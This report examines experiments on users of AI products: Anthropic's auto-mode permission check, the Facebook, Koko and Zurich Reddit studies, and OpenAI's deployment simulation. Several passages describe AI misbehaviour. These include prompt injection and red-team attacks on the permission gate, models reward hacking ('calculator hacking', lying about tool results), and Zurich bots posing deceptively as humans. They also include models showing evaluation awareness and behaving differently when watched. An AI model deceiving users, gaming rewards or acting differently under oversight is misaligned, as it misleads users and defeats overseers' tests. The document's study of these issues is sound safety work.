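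*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), found that an early version missed 81% of unauthorised actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Its test was much harder than Anthropic's 52 cases, and the results aren't comparable. People didn't review the same actions, so the study can't show whether they would have done better.

The August results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the trial. A check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. The low false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but Anthropic has changed the check since then.

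### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who allowed the company to use their data. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. The model found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

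This comparison covers real work, unlike the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage, however well users review them.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones:

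- manual approval: 1,000 × 6.3% = 63 sessions with serious harm
- auto mode: 3,000 × 2.4% = 72 sessions with serious harm

Auto mode would then look better among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. The real flagging rates may be much closer together, in which case the published gap would be a fair guide. Auto mode sessions may also run for longer, and the extra opportunities for harm in each one would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode.

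### Who checked the company's evidence

Anthropic designed and reported this research, and it had a commercial reason to want auto mode to succeed. The company says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so the figure doesn't prove that the feature made them more productive.

Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the check, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks that the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%, counting all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw.

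Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the assistant in material it reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With no permission check, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about 2 attempts in 2,160 if those were the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, the test can hardly show how much auto mode adds.

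The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

Many customers would not have reviewed Claude Code's actions carefully without auto mode. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Auto mode almost certainly makes people who skip the checks safer, but it could make careful reviewers less safe. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Customers can switch back to manual approval, but many may not, since most kept the lower reasoning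 setting in March even after Anthropic made the alternative more visible.

Anthropic could have measured the effect of the new default during its launch, which began with individual and team subscribers on 14 August and reached large businesses later. If it had randomized each customer's starting date within a plan, it could have spent several weeks comparing serious unintended harm between customers with and without the new default, counting all sessions, flagged or not. The latest versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode on every plan. People who still approve actions by hand mostly do so by choice, perhaps because their work is riskier, so comparing them with everyone else will be even less fair than it was in May and June.

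## Consent and ethical review of experiments on users

The paid testers in Anthropic's safety trial knew that researchers were evaluating them, but subscribers in the plan-mode test didn't know they were being tested until one of them examined the software. A university would normally have asked an ethics board before running either study, but a company can usually decide for itself. Three disputes over experiments by Facebook, Koko and the University of Zurich show what people object to when they find out afterwards.

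### Facebook and the emotions of 689,003 people

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the design. Software left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group, and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

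When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants wrote an average of about 177 words that week, so at this rate someone would write one fewer positive word roughly every six weeks.

Some users could still have been hurt. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, which could mean that everyone changed imperceptibly or that 2% of users changed by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. The researchers also counted words rather than asking users how they felt. The only selection criterion they mention is viewing Facebook in English, so the sample could have included teenagers and people with depression.

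The paper said that users gave "informed consent for this research" by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

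After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published a warning about the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). He wrote that Facebook had been under no obligation to follow the US research rules, but that its methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Facebook announced an internal review process for sensitive research that October.

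### Koko's AI-assisted replies

Koko runs an online service where people describe a problem anonymously and other users reply with support. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. Supporters could ask the model for a draft reply, then send it, edit it or write their own. Koko used this arrangement for about 30,000 messages.

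Morris reported that recipients rated AI-assisted messages higher than messages people had written alone, and that response times halved. Koko withdrew the feature anyway, because Morris felt simulated empathy was empty. The ratings are weak evidence that GPT-3's drafts were better. Supporters chose when to use GPT-3, so they may have used it for easier problems. A quick reply may also please someone in distress whatever it contains.

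Morris had also written that the messages stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. He replied that the feature was opt-in and that nobody had been paired with GPT-3 without knowing it. The messages carried a note saying that Koko's bot had helped to write them. Morris conceded that he could have worded the announcement better.

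If Koko's supporters could see the AI draft and refuse it, they gave a fairly good form of consent. The people asking for help had less choice, because a label on a finished reply tells them how it was written only after they have described their problem and received the answer. Koko could have asked them beforehand whether they would accept a reply drafted with AI.

Koko didn't submit the test to a review board. Morris said it would have been exempt from review because the data were anonymous, supporters could ignore the suggestions and Koko had no plans to publish. Anonymity protects privacy but doesn't make a bad reply to someone in crisis safer. The backlash damaged Koko's reputation but doesn't seem to have led to a legal penalty.

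### The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there over about four months to test how persuasive language models are, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

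The researchers did not tell the forum's users or volunteer moderators about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Their instructions to the AI falsely claimed that users had "provided informed consent", according to iAfrica.

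Unlike the other two experiments, this one went to an ethics committee beforehand. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers broke Reddit's rules and told participants nothing until the experiment was over. They were able to do this because the committee's advice was not legally binding.

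The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit suspended the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult the communities involved.

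In the draft results, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, and the AI comments overall did three to six times as well as human ones. These figures are hard to interpret because some comments relied on invented experiences, so their success may reflect trust in a survivor's testimony more than the AI's skill at arguing. Honest human commenters couldn't invent a past to suit each reader. A delta also doesn't show whether someone still held the new view a week later.

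The researchers also had alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users who hadn't agreed to it. Such a test can't show how people respond in a live argument, but a study could do so with volunteers who have agreed to debate unidentified partners, some of them AI.

Much of the harm may have fallen on the forum. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans there. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which she later wrote with her colleagues Zimmer and Matias, calls the experiment plainly unethical. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if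 we’re being persuaded* asks why the company waited for the moderators to complain before banning them.

### Wrongs that leave no injury

One criticism of these experiments is that accepting terms of service isn't informed consent. In academic research, consent normally means that people learn what a study is for, how long it lasts and what risks it carries, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty. A Facebook user who had read the whole data policy would have learned none of this about the experiment. They could have left Facebook, but they couldn't have chosen to leave only the study, because they didn't know about it.

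The other complaint is that hidden manipulation wrongs people even if it does them no harm. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if the friend never finds out. Facebook similarly tried to change people's emotions without their knowledge, for a purpose that wasn't theirs. If this is right, the experiment's tiny effects don't excuse it.

This complaint may be too broad. Facebook's ranking software already selected which friends' posts people saw in order to hold their attention. Developers choose every chatbot's tone partly for its effect on users. If hidden influence is always wrong, the ordinary product is wrong too, and stopping the experiments wouldn't fix that.

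A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. People who use a ranked feed or a chatbot can reasonably expect the company to shape what they see at least partly for their benefit. They don't expect it to hide a friend's good news to see whether they become sadder. The Zurich experiment was worse, because lying about who is speaking defeats the purpose of a forum where people come to argue with one another. Koko's labelled drafts are the easiest of the three to defend.

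### Meyer's defence of A/B tests

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar at the US health system Geisinger, thinks outrage over experiments on users is often misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion" in which people object when a company tests a practice on some of its users, but not when it imposes the same practice on everyone without testing it.

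Her argument depends on comparing the test with what the company would otherwise do. Suppose the company could acceptably give everyone either version A or version B, and doesn't know which is better. If it assigns the versions at random, each user gets something the company could acceptably have given everyone. Nobody faces an extra risk, and the company learns which version to keep. A company that launches B for everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without a control group, so it learns much less.

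The argument has some force when applied to Facebook. Before the study, researchers had suggested that seeing friends' happiness online might make people feel worse. Facebook was already showing hundreds of millions of people a selection of cheerful posts without knowing whether the posts had this effect. The experiment showed a small share of them a different selection and found that, if anything, happy posts had the opposite effect.

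Medicine has had a similar debate. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that evaluating small changes to usual care may be more quality improvement than research, and that randomising patients doesn't necessarily turn an evaluation into research.

But Meyer's comparison of launches and tests leaves out how easily users can notice harm. When a company gives everyone the same new version, users can compare their experiences, journalists can review it and critics can complain. In a hidden test like the one of Claude Code's plan mode, two people get different products and neither knows why. An A/B test exposes fewer people to a bad version but makes it harder for them to notice, so the company running it takes on more of the responsibility for finding harm.

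The argument also doesn't justify the Zurich researchers' experiment. Few people would accept filling the whole forum with bots that claimed to be rape survivors, so the researchers can't defend using such bots by saying they did it in only some discussions.

### Do people dislike experiments or bad policies?

Meyer and colleagues tested the illusion that comparing two acceptable policies is worse than adopting either one. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on every doctor's badge, others that the director would hang up posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other and compare the results.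 People often judged the experiment inappropriate even though they found both the badges and the posters acceptable. The effect appeared in nine subject areas, and education and scientific knowledge didn't reduce it.

Participants gave several reasons. Some thought the director needed consent to try a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them. Others assumed that experts already knew, or ought to know, what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

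*Critical Condition* (2020), by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, concluded instead that people dislike certain policies, not experimentation itself. In six studies, people judged either a company's policy changes or an experiment that tested them. When people found all the policies acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception or a lack of consent. When one policy was unacceptable, they disliked the experiment less than that policy.

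They also offered a statistical explanation for Meyer's results. Suppose half of a group rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, while the other half does the reverse. Both policies average 3.5. If everyone gives an experiment comparing the two the same rating as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2. It then looks much less popular than either policy, even though nobody rates it lower than both.

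Meyer's group answered this in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, which the averages can't explain. Researchers then disputed how general the effect is. Mazar and colleagues replicated one of the original studies but concluded from six altered versions that the effect "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the altered versions changed several things at once, including the number of questions and how many hospitals each person judged.

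Together, these studies suggest that some people dislike experiments as such, but that this depends heavily on the scenario. They don't settle whether Facebook's critics were under an illusion. Most people would presumably also have objected if Facebook had hidden their friends' happy posts from everyone. If so, the critics were objecting to the treatment, not the randomisation. Surveys also can't show whether an experiment is ethical, because people can wrongly approve of an experiment or wrongly object to it.

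### When a company suspects one version of harm

Meyer's argument depends on either version being acceptable for everyone. In medicine, researchers who randomise patients are supposed to be uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Product teams usually test a new version because they expect it to do better on some measure. Expecting this is harmless if the measure is loading time, but not if employees have warned that the new version may hurt people.

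Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and its maker thinks there is a 30% chance that a new personality would cause a mental health crisis in one extra user per 10,000. Seven users in 10,000 have such crises anyway. Launching to everyone would cause 1,000 extra crises if the suspicion is right, so the expected number is 300. The company could instead run a test first and launch unless it finds a statistically significant rise:

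| What the company does | Chance of detecting the harm, if real | Expected extra crises |
|---|---|---|
| Launches to everyone | none | 300 |
| Tests on 100,000 users, then decides | 13% | about 260 |
| Tests on 1.2 million users, then decides | 80% | about 90 |
| Doesn't release it | not needed | 0 |

Each test needs a control group of the same size. In this example, Meyer is right that either test is better than an untested launch. But the small test is barely better, because it would probably miss the harm and the company would then launch with more confidence than before. If the suspicion proved correct, the larger test would cause about 120 extra crises among the people in it, none of whom would have agreed to take the risk.

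A company that suspects harm therefore has to compare the test with other options besides a full launch. It could drop the new personality, look for the fault in offline evaluations, or try it on informed adults with someone watching for signs of distress. If the personality would improve engagement only slightly, users lose very little when the company drops it. A careful trial could be worth some risk if the personality might save lives, for instance by recognising suicidal users better.

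In April 2025, some OpenAI staff already thought HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, was too eager to validate users. Their doubts weakened the case for testing it on users without telling them. Releasing it to everyone despite those doubts was harder to defend, because the test had involved only some users.

Sometimes the existing version of a product is suspected of causing harm, as when OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break. A test of such reminders leaves the control group no worse off than before, but the company should decide in advance how long it will withhold a promising protection from that group.

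### Why US research rules rarely reach companies

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with people, covers studies that the federal government conducts or funds. It does not cover A/B tests that a technology company pays for itself, though many universities apply its standards to all their research. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company can say that its test was not research because it only wanted to know which button or chatbot its customers preferred.

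Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices regardless of who funds them, so a company that tested a chatbot as a medical treatment might need a review board. Maryland law also extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state, and two law professors there, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken it.

When universities and companies work together, an experiment can go without ethical review. Cornell's board didn't review the Facebook study because the company had carried it out. A board may also focus on whether researchers see personal data. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of Covid vaccination adverts in six countries on Meta's A/B testing platform. Because the researchers saw only aggregate figures, the University of Texas at Austin's board found the test exempt, and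 the researchers didn't ask for consent. That is sensible for mild health adverts, but the same reasoning would exempt a distressing experiment, which can hurt people even if no researcher learns their names.

Applying the Common Rule to companies wouldn't always require them to get consent. A review board can waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must inform participants afterwards where appropriate. A board might well have approved the Facebook study on those terms, perhaps requiring it to exclude teenagers and send users a message at the end. The study mainly lacked an independent person who could ask for such changes.

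### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing high-risk AI systems on people before release. They cover uses on a list in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. A company that wants to try such a system in real conditions, outside a supervised testing programme called a regulatory sandbox, must:

- submit a test plan to the national authority, which in most cases has 30 days to object before the plan counts as approved
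- register the test and limit it to six months, with one possible extension of six more
- obtain informed consent after explaining the test's purpose, its duration and the right to refuse
- let people leave at any time without giving a reason, and delete their data if they ask
- make sure that the system's decisions can be reversed or ignored
- report serious incidents to the authority

Some police uses are exempt from the consent rule. For everyone else, these conditions are much closer to those of a medical trial than an A/B test. A recruiter testing a new AI system on real applicants would have to tell them about the test and let them refuse.

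Most of the experiments described so far would fall outside these rules. Ordinary chatbots, image generators and search summaries aren't on the high-risk list. The rules also concern systems that aren't yet on the market, whereas companies run most A/B tests on products they already sell. A separate part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to an experiment with an average effect as small as Facebook's.

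The testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. But the amendment that banned nudification tools also postponed the main duties for the listed systems until 2 December 2027. The testing rules let companies try a system on people before it meets those duties, so companies have little reason to use the rules until the duties apply.

### The US inquiry into chatbot testing

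In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm from chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks each company for its assessments of negative effects before the first release and before every materially different update. Companies must state which harms they looked for, which metrics and thresholds they used, who approved the release and why they rejected any protective measures. They must also hand over documents about concerns that employees raised. The order's definition of "research" explicitly includes A/B tests, so a company can't leave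 them out by calling them product development.

Georgetown Law had asked some of the same questions about HH in July 2025. If OpenAI treated HH as a material update, its reply to the FTC should contain the answers. The public may never see them, because the FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

The FTC's report on its inquiry was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, and the agency doesn't appear to have published it since. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the study could give lawmakers evidence to replace anecdotes and would inform the FTC's own enforcement. He told MLex that the agency had chosen only a few firms so that its report wouldn't be out of date when it came out. By that June, at least seven states had already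 restricted how chatbots interact with minors.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into possible harm to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies in October 2026. Unlike the 2025 study, which didn't include Anthropic, this investigation concerns possible violations of the law.

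### Review boards and their workload

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" for companies in 2013, before the Facebook dispute. A board inside the company understands the product and can answer quickly, but its members depend on the company for their salaries. Outsiders are more independent but slower, and a company may not want to show them unreleased features. A board with both kinds of members could reduce these problems, especially if it had to publish its decisions.

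It would be impractical for a board to review every test. LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year by 2018, or about 20 each working day. If three people spent two hours on each one, the company would need some 17 full-time reviewers, and most of their time would go to tests of things like fonts and loading times. Reviewing only the 2% of tests most likely to affect users' emotions, beliefs or relationships would leave about 100 a year, which a small board could manage.

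Somebody then has to choose the 2%, and product teams might describe a new personality as a change of "tone" to avoid a review. A board could discourage this by checking a random sample of the tests that teams called harmless. The board also needs the power to stop a test. The Zurich committee spotted most of the problems in advance but could only give advice.

### Asking users to take part

Companies could also ask users once whether they are willing to join experiments, describe the kinds of changes involved, and let them leave at any time. Users who agreed could still be randomly assigned to a version without knowing which one they had or what hypothesis was being tested.

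If the company asked for consent, fewer people would take part, and they would differ from those who refused. If 20% of ten million users agreed, the company would have two million volunteers, fewer than the roughly 2.4 million it would need for the larger test of the risky personality. People who are lonely or especially attached to a chatbot might be more or less likely to agree. The company could compare volunteers' past behaviour with everyone else's, but that wouldn't reveal every difference.

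A company could inform users afterwards about low-risk tests that would fail if people knew about them in advance. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends this when advance disclosure might distort an experiment. Facebook could have sent its 689,003 participants a short message in the second week. Some would have been angry, but others might have reported effects that couldn't be detected by counting words. But telling people later doesn't undo an injury, so it can't replace consent for a risky test.

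### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule sets out, before a test begins, which results will end it early. In medical trials, a committee often applies the rule, using results that the researchers running the trial do not see. A chatbot company could ask staff outside the product team to check every day for signs of distress in users, and let them switch off the new version.

Frequent checks raise the number of false alarms. If two versions are identical and the company uses the usual 5% threshold, five evenly spaced checks will show a false difference about 14% of the time, and ten checks about 19%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but then the company takes longer to stop a test that is doing real harm. For a cosmetic new personality, a company should tolerate more false alarms, because stopping without good reason only causes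 a delay.

Waiting for statistical significance makes little sense for very serious events. A single conversation in which the new version encourages a suicide should be enough to pause the test while someone finds out why. A stopping rule based on crashes and cancellations wouldn't have ended the test of HH.

### The cost of publishing

If companies published their tests, outsiders could check how they looked for harm, and other companies could avoid repeating a dangerous experiment. At present, companies have good reason not to publish. The public learned of all three experiments because the people who ran them disclosed them: Facebook in a journal, Morris on Twitter and the Zurich team in a message to the moderators. A company that had run the same tests and said nothing would probably have escaped criticism. In 2014 Meyer and other ethicists warned in Nature, in *Misjudgements will drive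 social trials underground*, that the attacks on Facebook could discourage companies from publishing their tests.

A duty to publish would remove the advantage of silence only if it applied to every large company. It could be limited to tests that a review board had classed as risky, and companies could delay publication by perhaps six months to protect commercial plans. Each entry would state what the company changed, how many people were involved, which harms it measured and whether it stopped the test early. Companies would object that rivals could learn from the entries, and some might test less and launch more changes untested. To prevent that, the duty would have to cover risky launches as well as experiments.

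## Replaying past conversations to test a model before release

Most of the harms described so far came to light only after people had started using the new version. OpenAI now tries to find some faults earlier by replaying old conversations. It takes a conversation someone had with an existing ChatGPT model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and checks that reply for faults. The user never sees the new reply. OpenAI announced this method, which it calls deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with how ChatGPT models behaved after release.

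### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
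4. Another model grades each reply against a fixed description of each known fault. The share of replies with a fault becomes the forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the actual rate with the forecast.

OpenAI's usual safety tests can't predict how often users will run into a model's failures. The "challenging prompts" in these tests come from real conversations, but OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in about 0.04% of its replies to real users. The prompts can still show whether a model has improved on known weaknesses.

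### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about what a tool had returned. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's launch. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, which the published results use. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by 20 April, but they say that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

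Across the launches, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these examples per 100,000 replies show:

| Fault | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
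|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for hate can be worked out by hand. OpenAI's sample from GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 conversations. If the simulation used all of them, a forecast of 25.1 per 100,000 means that the grader flagged about 50 of GPT-5.4's new replies:

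50 ÷ 200,000 = 25 per 100,000

To get the error factor, the researchers divide the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller:

- simulation: 39.0 ÷ 25.1 ≈ 1.6
- assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue: 39.0 ÷ 17.9 ≈ 2.2

The simulation correctly predicted that hate would become more common, but it predicted only about a third of the rise. It forecast about 25 hateful replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 39. The forecast was based on 50 flagged replies, and chance alone could shift that count by about 14 either way, which gives a range of 18 to 32 per 100,000. The actual rate was above that range, so the simulation must also have differed from real use in some way.

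The forecast for lying about tools was much more impressive, since the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. But the simulation got the direction wrong for the two faults closest to the harms that led to lawsuits against OpenAI. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did so two and a half times as often. It also predicted a small fall in reinforcing delusions, but the rate rose by about half, though that forecast was based on perhaps six replies.

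### Predicting which faults will get worse

For a release decision, the direction of a change may matter more than the exact rate. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI's simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the prompts, from three launches combined. They cover only disallowed content, such as hate and violence, and leave out emotional reliance and delusions. Three of the 13 changes were in extremist content. None of the models had failed a challenging prompt on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation was right about 9 of the other 10 changes, and the prompts about 7. The simulation's extremism forecasts were also fragile. For GPT-5.4,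 it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 replies per 100,000, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

Both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

A company could also forecast that each fault's rate will stay the same. The simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4, but it was not significantly better overall. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor for every fault in the group. OpenAI also can't know before a release which faults' rates will change that much.

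Williams and colleagues report that, after seeing the outcomes, they found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. They corrected this error, which had made the simulation look better compared with the simple rule. They also corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse. The simulation still narrowly beat the prompts on a test of statistical significance, but the researchers no longer treat that result as confirming their hypothesis.

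### Calculator hacking

A fixed set of test prompts can easily miss a fault that nobody has seen before. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes opened its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, like the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned to say to get more hearts. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations from these launches.

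When OpenAI later had GPT-5.1 reply in GPT-5's old conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the fault before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain it, because GPT-5.1 produced it when replying to ordinary requests.

This is one success with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test, so it doesn't show how many unknown faults the audit would miss. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit reliably notices any fault that appears at least ten times, this result supports their earlier prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 replies per 100,000.

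The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled. OpenAI says the simulation's worst errors can be roughly ten times larger than the median error of 1.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, or 14 times the median.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply in its own real conversations, so that only the simulation's software and tools differed from real use. They then compared these replies with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the software and tools. Without that problem, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and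 they have since fixed this.

The fix should help, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown by how much. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was still 1.5-fold. OpenAI also reported no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6, but this is less reassuring because an earlier simulation missed most of that behavior.

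### Whether models recognise the simulation

A safety test can be useless if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because the model may behave well for the test and differently with customers. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem, since real people wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues showed conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test or real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, such as exam questions and set coding tasks, the figure was 99% to 100%, largely because of their format. Many of the real conversations it wrongly classed as tests came from people trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

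The researchers also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded or watched. OpenAI calls this metagaming. A model can do it without having a view on whether it is in a test, for example by following an instruction only because someone might notice a violation. They found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of tests designed to reveal scheming.

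These results are strong evidence that simulated chats look much more real than conventional tests, but weaker evidence about what a model recognises, since it may not write everything down. In one of OpenAI's tests, further training cut metagaming from 55% of cases to 3%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

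The problem has grown with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

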